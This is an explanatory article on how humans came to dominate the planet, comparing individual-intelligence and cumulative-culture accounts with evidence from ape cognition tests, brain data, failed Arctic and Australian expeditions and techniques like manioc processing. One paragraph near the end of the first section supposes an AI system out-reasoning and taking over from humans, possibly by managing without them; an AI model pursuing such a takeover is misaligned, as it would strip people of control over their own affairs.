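# Why humans came to dominate the planet: individual intelligence, cumulative culture, writing and institutions

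## What needs explaining, and which explanations compete?

Humans are a single primate species that spread from Africa to almost every habitat on land and now outweigh all wild mammals combined. They did this without unusual strength, speed or natural weapons. Anthropologists, psychologists and economists have offered several explanations, which differ mainly in how much weight they give to individual reasoning and how much to the skills, tools and rules that groups build up and pass on.

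### Measures of dominance

Ecologists often compare animals by biomass, the total weight of all living members of a group. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36% of the world's mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals, including whales, 5%. The gap between humans and wild mammals is wider on land. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) estimate that humans weigh about 430 million tonnes in total and wild land mammals about 20 million. By this measure, humans dominate only the large animals. Wild land animals outweigh people roughly ten to one when insects and other invertebrates are included.

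Geographic range is another measure. Humans occupy a larger range than any other land vertebrate (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011, *The cultural niche*), and by 5,000 years ago they lived in virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands of Oceania. *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (Chamie, 2026) puts the human population at 8.3 billion, four times the figure of a century ago, while the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts it at 8.2 billion.

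The timing of humans' rise differs greatly between these measures. People had nearly completed their spread 5,000 years ago, when hardly anyone could write and there were no engines. Most of the growth in biomass is much more recent. Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, 90 million 10,000 years ago and 250 million in 1850. Mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. People and their animals account for the growth, which fertiliser, better crops and fossil fuels made possible. So an explanation of how foragers settled the Arctic may not explain what has happened since 1850.

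### A short timeline

The human line separated from the chimpanzee line about 6 million years ago. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, so nobody has found worked stone from nearly the first half of the line's history. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago. Farming began some 11,000 years ago, when there were about 4 million people, according to *Circling the drain* (2022). Writing followed in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* (2024) puts the population in 1700 at about 600 million. Mechanised industry took hold in Britain later in the 1700s, and the population grew fastest after that, rising from one billion to eight billion in barely two centuries, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* (2026).

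The long delay between the appearance of our species and its lasting expansion also needs explaining. Some groups left Africa well over 100,000 years ago, but they contributed little or nothing to the ancestry of people alive today. The lasting dispersal began about 50,000 years ago. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) looked for what had changed by then. They collected 479 dated occupation layers from African sites and fitted two kinds of statistical model, one in which people's tolerance of different climates stayed fixed over time and one in which it could change. The second kind performed clearly better in 91 of 100 runs. From about 70,000 years ago, people made increasing use of forests and deserts, so those who later left Africa were already used to living in many kinds of environment.

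Hallett and colleagues see no sign that a single widespread invention or a sudden rise in mental capacity caused this change, since complex weapons and symbolic objects are older. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that one mutation for intelligence led people to spread across the world. It is not very strong evidence, because stones and charcoal are a poor record of what people could think, and the cause of the change remains unknown.

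### Four terms and a kayak

Boyd and colleagues recount an example that introduces the vocabulary of the debate. Inuit hunters in West Greenland used to paddle hard at their prey and throw a harpoon over the bow. When guns arrived, they found that the kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the boat, which did not help. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships, but the plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, rather badly, and hid their rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. There the rudders happened to steady the boat enough for hunters to shoot from it. Over the next fifty years, small improvements produced the modern kayak keel.

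Reimer's trial with the line was *individual learning*, which means finding something out by one's own trial, error or reasoning, without information from others. The younger hunters relied on *social learning*, which means acquiring behaviour or knowledge by watching, copying or being taught by others. Most real learning mixes the two, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) stresses. Reimer's plate is an example, since he got the idea from European ships.

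The fifty years of improvement are an instance of *cumulative culture*, in which socially learned skills and knowledge improve over generations until they exceed what one person could invent. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, traces the term to the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who introduced it in 1993 to explain the gap between human and animal traditions. Tomasello calls the process the *ratchet effect*. Learners keep an improvement, so the next generation starts from there.

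Groups can also lose knowledge they have accumulated. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their belongings. The group then had no kayaks for about forty years. They remembered that kayaks existed but could not work out how to build one, and they got them back only when migrants arrived from Baffin Island around 1862.

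### The cognitive niche

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the idea of a cognitive niche in 1987, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later stated it more fully in *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010). His argument starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats, except fruit, is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Over many generations, prey evolve speed or armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences. Humans can instead reason about cause and effect to devise a trap, a poison or a way of cooking out a toxin within one lifetime, while their prey can respond only at the pace of natural selection.

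One of Pinker's examples is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö hunt armadillos in the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around it, smoke it with slow-burning material from old termite nests, seal the other exits where smoke comes out, and listen at the ground for movement. On one occasion, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, a man knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. They marked the spot, measured off the length of vine on the surface, and found the animal with the next hole.

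Pinker grants that some of this know-how came from earlier generations. He also thinks that language, cooperation and intelligence drove one another's evolution. People can share knowledge without losing it, so a talking species gains more from each discovery, and people with something to trade have a reason to cooperate. But he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind, beyond "what we call 'history'".

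### The cultural niche

Boyd and colleagues reply that nobody is clever enough to work out alone what even a small foraging society knows. Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, whose needs included layered caribou-skin clothing, snow houses with heat-saving tunnels, lamps that burn seal fat, and bows made of driftwood and antler and backed with lashed sinew. They think humans succeed chiefly by learning such locally adapted know-how from one another. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) extends the argument to all of human evolution and attributes human success to "collective brains", populations whose members learn from each other over generations.

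Their theoretical objection to the cognitive niche concerns what copying is good for. The obvious answer is that it saves effort, and it turns out to be insufficient. A stripped-down version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose that the right behaviour for the local conditions is worth *b*, and that working it out for oneself costs *c*, so an individual learner ends up with *b* − *c*. An imitator pays nothing but gets *b* only with probability *p*, the chance that the copied behaviour still suits the time and place. While imitators are rare, *p* is high and copying pays better, so imitators multiply. As they do, more of them copy other imitators, the information goes stale in a changing environment, and *p* falls. The spread stops when

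*pb* = *b* − *c*.

At that point everybody gets *b* − *c*, the same as in a population without copying. Imitators have been free-riding on the learners, and the population is no better adapted than before.

Culture, then, raises a population's success only if it improves the stock of information. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. People can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not. They can add small improvements to an inherited design, which is much easier than designing from scratch. They can also copy whoever appears most skilled or successful, which is called payoff-biased copying. An Inuit hunter might copy the shape of his bow from the best bowyer in his camp and the sinew lashing from the best hunter in the next one, and so make a better bow than anybody had before without anyone inventing anything.

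The model challenges only part of the cognitive niche account. Pinker also says that people build on each other's discoveries, which does more than save effort. The remaining dispute is whether building on discoveries depends on insight. If Pinker is right, somebody in each society should understand why its techniques work and be able to pass that understanding on. Boyd and colleagues expect many techniques to be causally opaque, meaning that their users cannot tell why the steps work.

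Genetic evidence will probably not decide between Pinker's and Henrich's explanations. Pinker proposes testing whether genes that affect intelligence, language or sociality show signs of natural selection in the human lineage, and he cites early findings on FOXP2, a gene whose mutation impairs speech. But Henrich also expects selection on the brain, because he argues that fire, cooking and other products of culture drove its expansion.

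### Accounts that put cooperation first

Other explanations start from cooperation. Tomasello argues that the decisive difference from other apes is shared intentionality, the ability and the wish to form a joint goal with someone else and keep track of each other's part in it. He thinks it evolved among early humans who had to forage together to eat, and that teaching, norms and cumulative culture grew out of it. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis focus more on motives in *A Cooperative Species* (2011). They argue that people evolved to help non-relatives and to punish shirkers even when doing so left them worse off, partly because groups with many such people did better in conflicts with other groups. Pinker thinks selection between groups is unnecessary here and explains the same cooperation by its benefits to the individual.

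Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace cumulative culture to social structure. Living hunter-gatherers share camps with unrelated people, divide tasks and move often between camps. Migliano and Vinicius argue that this way of life came first, and that faithful copying, teaching and the recombination of ideas evolved as adaptations to it.

### What all sides accept

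None of these authors thinks individual intelligence is dispensable. Boyd and colleagues concede that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), which favours the cultural explanation, gives individual intelligence a key role but describes it as relatively weak. It is effective, on this account, because many people apply it generation after generation. Social learning may even require a minimum level of individual ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) reports that social learning takes hold reliably only among agents of intermediate ability, because less able agents behave too unreliably to be worth copying and very able ones have little need to copy.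 Derex considers it an open question how far cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning, or whether causal reasoning merely speeds it up.

### Three questions that are easily confused

Part of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

One question is what set humans apart from the other apes. The differences developed over some 6 million years and include changes to brains and bodies, so genes must be part of the answer.

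Another question is what raised human power over the last 10,000 years. The population has grown about two-thousandfold since farming began, far too fast for better brains to be the main reason. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich even argue that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by animals without cultural learning.

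Another question is why one person or group is more powerful than another living at the same time. Traits that all humans share cannot explain that difference, even if they helped the species become dominant.

People often use evidence on one of these questions to answer another. Pinker supports his account of the Pleistocene by pointing to what science, corporations and armies achieve today, yet he also says that the rules of modern institutions do not come naturally to people. The Inuit parka is good evidence that a culture can hold more knowledge than one person could work out alone, but it does not explain why only one line of apes developed such a culture.

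The answers also matter outside anthropology. If humans took over from other large animals because each human reasons better than each ape, then an agent that reasoned better than humans, perhaps an AI system, might take over from them in turn. If human power lies mostly in knowledge and organisation that many people built up over thousands of years, better reasoning would not be enough. The agent would also have to acquire that knowledge and get people to work with it, or manage without them.

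## How much smarter is one human than one ape?

Adult humans can read, multiply and plan a year ahead, and no ape can. But adults have spent decades learning from other people, so comparing them with apes does not show how much of the difference comes from the individual brain and how much from culture. Psychologists have therefore tested children too young for school and compared how fast different species learn artificial tasks, while neuroscientists have counted brain cells.

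### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In the largest direct comparison, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans 16 tasks to decide between two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans instead evolved particular skills for communicating and learning in a cultural group, as the *cultural intelligence hypothesis* holds, then at some age children should be far ahead on social tasks but level with apes on physical ones.

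The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. Each participant spent three to five hours with a human experimenter, spread over several days. These are the percentages of correct responses:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
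| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Tracking a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking it after a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Tracking it after hiding places swap | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Choosing the larger quantity | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Adding quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Locating a reward by noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Locating it by a change in shape | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
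| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social tasks, average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding cues such as pointing | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to obtain a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Adjusting gestures to the other's attention | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Recognising what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

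The averages fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis well, but they depend heavily on two tasks. The copying task had only three trials. Because it counts for a third of the social average, it produces about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the gap shrinks from 38 points to 20. The stick task, one of the physical tasks, had a single trial, which most children failed. On the other three tasks about cause and effect, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%.

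Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better on these causal tasks and offered a second interpretation. Humans may be better at reasoning about hidden causes of every kind, including other people's intentions. That would fit Pinker's cognitive niche theory at least as well as it fits the cultural account.

The tie on physical tasks is also partly due to the children's age. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have roughly the physical skills of chimpanzees. The tie is therefore a poor guide to how much smarter humans are in general. The finding that children's social skills are more advanced than their physical ones is more informative.

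### Were the tests fair to apes?

The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the procedure handicapped the apes on the social tasks. The children had a parent beside them, heard spoken instructions and were tested by a member of their own species, while the apes were confined alone and tested by a member of another species. Apes do learn from familiar apes, and chimpanzee groups in Africa maintain local traditions that way.

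Herrmann and colleagues replied that parents and spoken instructions would have helped on physical tasks too, so only the experimenter's species could explain a gap limited to social tasks. The one earlier study that compared ape and human demonstrators had found no difference. The team had also measured how readily each participant approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness did not predict social scores in any species.

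In their reply, however, they wrote that apes are skilled social learners but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children prefer to follow the method they saw. A score of 10% on the copying task may thus reflect unwillingness to copy as much as inability.

Another worry is that the apes were captive, though their surroundings were richer than those of most captive apes. *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008), a reply to earlier criticism by Boesch, argues that experimenters can compare species validly if they take enough care.

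Other teams have since used the battery widely. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists ten further primate species, four parrot species and a second group of chimpanzees that have been tested with it. Bonobos performed similarly to the other apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely on a par with apes, although monkeys' brains are much smaller. Either a bigger brain does little for these skills, or the battery is too coarse to detect its effect. The second explanation seems more likely, because apes clearly outperform monkeys in experiments on learning speed.

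### Ayumu and the numerals

A young chimpanzee named Ayumu is the best-known case of an ape apparently outdoing humans. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) described six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, that had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the test that made Ayumu famous, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in numerical order from memory.

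The shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, left no time to scan the screen by moving the eyes. Ayumu still got about 79% of trials right, almost as many as at longer exposures, while the average for nine university students fell to about 38%. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the students' average, so even in the original data not every chimpanzee had the advantage.

Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, pointed out that Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not. They gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students more intensively, with 200 trials a day, five days a week, for up to 15,000 trials, and both substantially outperformed Ayumu.

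Matsuzawa reported in 2009 that chimpanzees could recall eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds with 80% accuracy. The published comparisons with trained humans used five numerals, which leaves open how the two species compare at eight. But the five-numeral results do not support the popular claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than people.

Working memory is the information someone can hold in mind and use at the same time, and the numeral task covers only a small part of it. In a wider review, *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) put its capacity at two items, give or take one, in chimpanzees and seven, give or take two, in human adults. They place chimpanzees level with children of four or five. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports a higher estimate, equivalent to a seven-year-old, from a task that needed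 no long training. The chimpanzees searched containers for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried.

### Learning speed

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that human brains take in, store and share out more information per unit of time, and that this general advantage, rather than a special social skill, explains human success.

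Their clearest evidence concerns the speed of learning. In an oddity task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the one that differs. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees 2,208. Children aged three to five took 203 on average, and six-year-olds 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. How much smarter a human is therefore depends on the task. The toddlers had no lead in judging quantities, while slightly older children learned an abstract rule more than ten times as fast as chimpanzees.

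Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a larger memory could produce abilities that look entirely new. They used a computer model that searches for the shortest rule for generating a sequence. For *abbabbabb*, the rule is to repeat *abb* three times. In a very short sequence, any rule is at least as long as the sequence, so even an ideal learner can only memorise it. The model began to detect patterns once it could hold more than four or five items. If a chimpanzee holds only about two, it may be unable to find many rules, however long it practises.

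The trial counts do not measure inborn ability alone. A child of four has already learned words such as "same" and "different" from other people. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that children under four can solve harder problems about relations only when someone gives them a word for the relation. Chimpanzees also do better on such problems after experimenters teach them symbols for "same" and "different". Some of the children's lead may therefore come from vocabulary.

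### Brain size and neuron counts

Human brains are roughly three times the size of great apes' brains. Size is a rough measure because some animals' neurons are packed more densely than others'. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that come from neurons and counting a sample. Her team found that humans have about 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer involved in planning and reasoning. She estimates that chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons, with 6 billion in the cortex.

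By this count, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up. Cantlon and Piantadosi also see no sign of a wholly new human brain region, and they attribute even the large prefrontal cortex mostly to growth. They note that crows, whose neurons are about as densely packed as those of primates, often perform about as well as monkeys and apes.

Humans do not have the most neurons of any animal. Herculano-Houzel's team counted 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human number, but nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion. In 2014 another team estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure. Herculano-Houzel expects much lower numbers in whales, because related land mammals have sparsely packed neurons. If the 2014 estimate is right,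 having many cortical neurons is not enough to make a species dominant. That would not show that neurons matter little, because whales also have no hands and cannot make fire.

Human brains did not keep growing as human power increased. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, say that expansion probably stopped at least 200,000 years ago, most likely because large heads made birth too dangerous. Neanderthals had brains about as large as modern humans' brains.

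Brains may even have shrunk since then. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed nearly a thousand skulls and dated a decline in brain size to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people who could rely on the group's knowledge needed smaller brains. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the following year and found no decline. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last century or so, and very few from the period when the decline supposedly happened. DeSilva's team has defended the claim that brains shrank but treats the date as open. Henrich and Muthukrishna accept a decline but spread it over the last 20,000 years, and suggest that the division of labour may have caused it. Because it is so uncertain whether and when brains shrank, the decline is weak evidence for any theory of its cause.

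### Why did human brains grow?

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so larger brains must have brought some benefit that outweighed the extra energy use. *The lemur baseline* lists the benefits usually proposed for primates in general: faster learning and better memory, finding and extracting food, and coping with rivals and partners in large groups.

In 2018, Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and two colleagues modelled another possible explanation for the growth of brains, the *cultural brain hypothesis*. On this view, brains grew because they could store and manage useful knowledge, and learning from others became the most efficient way to acquire it. Simulated individuals in the model inherit a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. They are born, learn, sometimes move to another group, and then survive or die. A larger brain raises the risk of death and useful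 knowledge lowers it, but brain size limits how much knowledge an individual can hold.

Under most conditions in the model, brain size and knowledge settle at a modest level, but under a few they drive each other upwards. Knowledgeable groups make a larger brain worth having, and larger brains let the group keep more knowledge. This escalation requires accurate copying, an environment in which knowledge brings large benefits, and a mating system that prevents a few males from fathering most of the young. It also requires ancestors who were already fairly good at learning alone, since otherwise there would be little worth copying. The model shows that the process could work, but not that it happened, because it assumes the link between brain size and knowledge.

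Henrich and Muthukrishna conclude from this work that natural selection favoured the extra neurons in human brains for learning from others and passing knowledge on, "not for individually solving problems". The human line added about 56 billion of these neurons over some two million years.

Rival accounts give more weight to food. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or mating system did, with fruit-eaters having larger brains than leaf-eaters. The following year Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner calculated which mix of challenges would favour growing a brain and body of human size. The best match was 60% ecological challenges faced alone, such as finding and preparing food, 30% cooperation with others against the environment, and 10% competition between groups. Herculano-Houzel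 argues that an ape living on raw food could not eat for enough hours a day to feed a human-sized brain, and that cooking removed that limit. Cooking would explain how our ancestors could feed a large brain, but the brain must still have given them some advantage.

Evidence from other animals does not clearly favour social explanations either. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) describes the findings as mixed. For example, woodpeckers that live in large, stable cooperative groups have smaller brains than other woodpeckers. This counts mainly against theories in which brains grew to manage relationships. It counts less against the cultural brain hypothesis, which is about learning useful things from companions, because such learning does not require large or quarrelsome groups.

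The food-based and cultural accounts also overlap. People learn to cook from each other, and González-Forero and Gardner suggested that culture may have strongly promoted brain growth by letting people keep benefiting from what they learned. The accounts disagree mainly about how much of the skill in finding and preparing food each person worked out alone.

Even if brains grew mainly for social learning, humans could still be good at solving problems by themselves. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that a social learner has to follow events at somebody else's pace, which takes attention and memory that are also useful for reasoning. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this idea in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species kept in similar conditions.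 This is consistent with selection for social learning also improving individual learning, but the support is modest because the study compared only two species, which may differ in other ways.

If this is right, a large brain would not be worth having for an animal with nobody to learn from. The threefold difference in brain size also would not measure how much more inventive one human is than one ape.

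### Is there such a thing as raw ability?

The next step would be to measure *raw innovative ability*, or how well an individual solves new problems without using what others have found. The phrase has two meanings, and people who argue about it often switch between them.

Intelligence can mean solving an unfamiliar problem without help, using whatever skills one has already learned. Humans are almost certainly much better at this than other animals, but culture is part of the reason. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite societies that traditionally counted "one, two, three, many". A schoolchild who has learned fractions can solve problems that the cleverest people there could not have solved. Schooling also raises scores on intelligence tests.

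The other meaning is how well a person would do after learning nothing from anyone. No neutral test of this exists, because the result depends on how the person grows up. A child who grew up among bears would probably cope worse than a bear, but only the bear would have had an upbringing its species is adapted to. Raising a child in isolation would not be a fair test either. In 1970 the authorities in Los Angeles found Genie, a girl of 13 whose father had kept her shut in a room for most of her life. She never acquired normal language. Her case is evidence of the effects of severe neglect on a human being, and a chimpanzee locked up in the same way would not have developed normally either.

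Raising apes among humans is more informative, but it has a similar limit. The bonobo Kanzi learned to understand spoken sentences, but his own utterances were shorter on average than a two-year-old's. Since even extensive teaching does not give an ape the abilities of a human child, part of the difference must be inborn. But this does not show whether humans are born better at solving problems or better at learning from others. The two probably overlap, because understanding an explanation takes many of the same abilities as finding it for oneself.

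Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. If so, a normal human mind needs culture to develop, and culture can't be treated as an addition to an intellect that would exist without it. Researchers can still study the narrower question of how people with an ordinary upbringing handle problems their culture never taught them to solve.

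## Could clever people work out for themselves what their culture knows?

Stranded explorers were capable adults who had to find food and shelter in places where other people had lived for centuries using inherited know-how. Boyd and colleagues treat such episodes as a natural experiment. If intelligence alone lets people adapt to new habitats, a well-supplied expedition with two years to work out how to live in one should manage about as well as the locals.

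### Franklin and Amundsen on King William Island

Sir John Franklin left Britain in 1845 with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the north of Canada. He was an experienced Arctic traveller, and his expedition was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years. In 1846 the ice trapped both ships off King William Island and held them through two winters. Franklin died in 1847. The following April the 105 men still alive abandoned the ships and set out on foot for the mainland, but none got home. Boyd writes in *Culture* that starvation and scurvy killed most of the expedition's 129 members. Lead from their food tins may also have weakened them.

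The island could support people. It lies in the territory of the Netsilik, a Central Inuit people who had lived in the region for at least 700 years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". But getting the fat takes skill. In winter the Netsilik hunted seals at the breathing holes the animals keep open in the sea ice. Each seal uses several holes, so hunters worked in teams to watch as many as possible. A hunter opened the icy cover, smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He then covered most of the hole with snow, laid a bit of down over the gap and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved, which meant a seal had arrived.

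The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his crew of six spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His party survived and went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. Boyd and colleagues attribute the two expeditions' different outcomes to Amundsen's access to Netsilik knowledge.

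### Burke, Wills and nardoo

Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860 and 1861. On the way back they reached their depot at Cooper Creek a few hours after the men waiting there had left, and they soon ran short of food. The local Aboriginal people, the Yandruwandha, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose hard spore cases can be ground into flour.

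The philosopher Neil Levy recounts what happened next in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). The explorers considered their hosts inferior, turned down further help and gathered nardoo for themselves. They ground it and mixed the powder with water, as they had seen the Yandruwandha do, but left out the step of roasting the spore cases first. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, so the explorers' meals filled their stomachs but probably hastened their deaths. Burke and Wills both died around the end of June 1861. Their companion John King joined the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

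Unlike Franklin's men, who never had the chance to watch and copy seal hunters, Burke and Wills had seen the technique for preparing nardoo and copied most of it. Their mistake was hard to notice because badly prepared nardoo still satisfies hunger.

### How much do the expeditions prove?

These stories are famous because people died, so they are a biased sample. In a less famous case, four Russian walrus hunters were stranded in 1743 on an uninhabited island in Svalbard with very little ammunition. They made spears and a bow from driftwood and scrap iron and lived on reindeer and bears, and three of them were still alive when a ship found them six years later. They had no local people to learn from, but they came from the Russian Arctic coast and already knew a good deal about living in the cold, so their survival does not show that reasoning alone is enough.

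Franklin's and Amundsen's parties differed in more than knowledge. Feeding a hundred men by hunting seals at breathing holes is far harder than feeding seven. Inuit witnesses later told searchers that a few families had met a party of the starving sailors, given them some seal meat and moved on. Franklin's men had little reason to practise hunting seals while they still had ship's food, and by the time it ran short many were ill. Lead poisoning would be a separate explanation from lack of knowledge, but scurvy is only partly separate, since fresh meat prevents it and better hunters would have had more. King survived at Cooper Creek because people gave him food, whether or not he learned to prepare it.

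The Norse settlers of Greenland had much more time than Franklin's crews, over four centuries. They exchanged objects with Inuit but never adopted Inuit harpoons, according to *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland*. This weakens the objection that Franklin's crews just needed longer. The comparison is imperfect, because the Norse kept livestock and so depended less on winter sealing.

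The expeditions are good evidence that one crew cannot work out the whole Netsilik way of life in a couple of years. But every part of it had at least one inventor, and we can learn little from the expeditions about whether those inventors understood what they were doing. Boyd and colleagues disagree with Pinker on that question.

### Manioc and other opaque techniques

Henrich's favourite example of a causally opaque technique is the preparation of bitter manioc, a staple root in the Amazon that contains dangerous amounts of cyanide. Amazonian cooks scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then let them stand for two days before anyone eats them. Henrich says few of these cooks have seen cyanide poisoning, because everyone follows the procedure, which to them is just what people have always done.

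Trial and error would be a poor guide here. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, cyanide does serious long-term harm in amounts too small to taste. Suppose a cook skipped the last two days. She would save time, the food would taste fine, and her family might seem healthy for years, so both reasoning and experience would lead her to keep the shortcut. Something like this has happened in parts of Africa, where farmers adopted manioc from the Americas. When drought or war led people to shorten the soaking, there were outbreaks of konzo, a disease that permanently paralyses the legs.

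Still, a procedure may be only partly opaque to the people who use it. A cook who has never heard of cyanide may know that raw roots are bitter and that soaking removes the bitterness, which is a useful partial theory. We also do not know what the people who developed the procedure understood.

Fijian food taboos are a clearer case, because researchers asked people for their reasons. Pregnant and breastfeeding women in the communities studied avoid several kinds of fish that are especially likely to carry toxins. Boyd and colleagues report that the women share the same taboos but explain them in different ways, and that they pass on little besides the taboos. Because the explanations vary from woman to woman, they are unlikely to be what keeps the practice in place.

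Anyone who learns an opaque technique has to copy steps that seem pointless, and children do this readily. In a 1993 experiment that Levy describes, an adult used a rake with its teeth pointing down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the solid edge, while children tended to copy the adult's worse method. Psychologists call the copying of useless steps *overimitation*. Though it looks foolish in a laboratory, the habit protects people learning to prepare manioc or nardoo, who could be poisoned if they dropped every step without an obvious purpose.

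Some overimitation is probably an effort to fit in, rather than a guess that an unnecessary step has a hidden purpose. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, cite an experiment in which children who already had a working solution switched to one that worked no better after seeing three other children use it. They switched more often when those children were watching. Whether children copy to fit in or because they assume a step has a purpose, they would preserve a technique that nobody understands.

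### How a tool can improve without anyone understanding it

Faithful copying preserves a technique but does not improve it. Payoff-biased copying can improve it, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a bow shoots 40 metres and ten learners each make a copy. None of them knows what makes a bow good, so their small errors change the range at random. The copies shoot 36, 37, 38, 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42 and 43 metres, an average of 39.4, which is 0.6 metres less than the original. If each new group of ten learners chose at random which bows to copy and made similar errors, the average would fall by 0.6 metres each generation and reach 37 after five.

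Suppose that everyone in the next group copies the 43-metre bow instead. With errors of the same size, their best bow shoots 46 metres. After five generations, the best bow shoots 55 metres and the average one 51.4. The bows improved even though more of the errors were harmful than helpful, and the learners only had to understand which arrow flew furthest. Gains would shrink as the bow approached the best possible design. They would also depend on how many people were making copies, which is the starting point of Henrich's model of population size.

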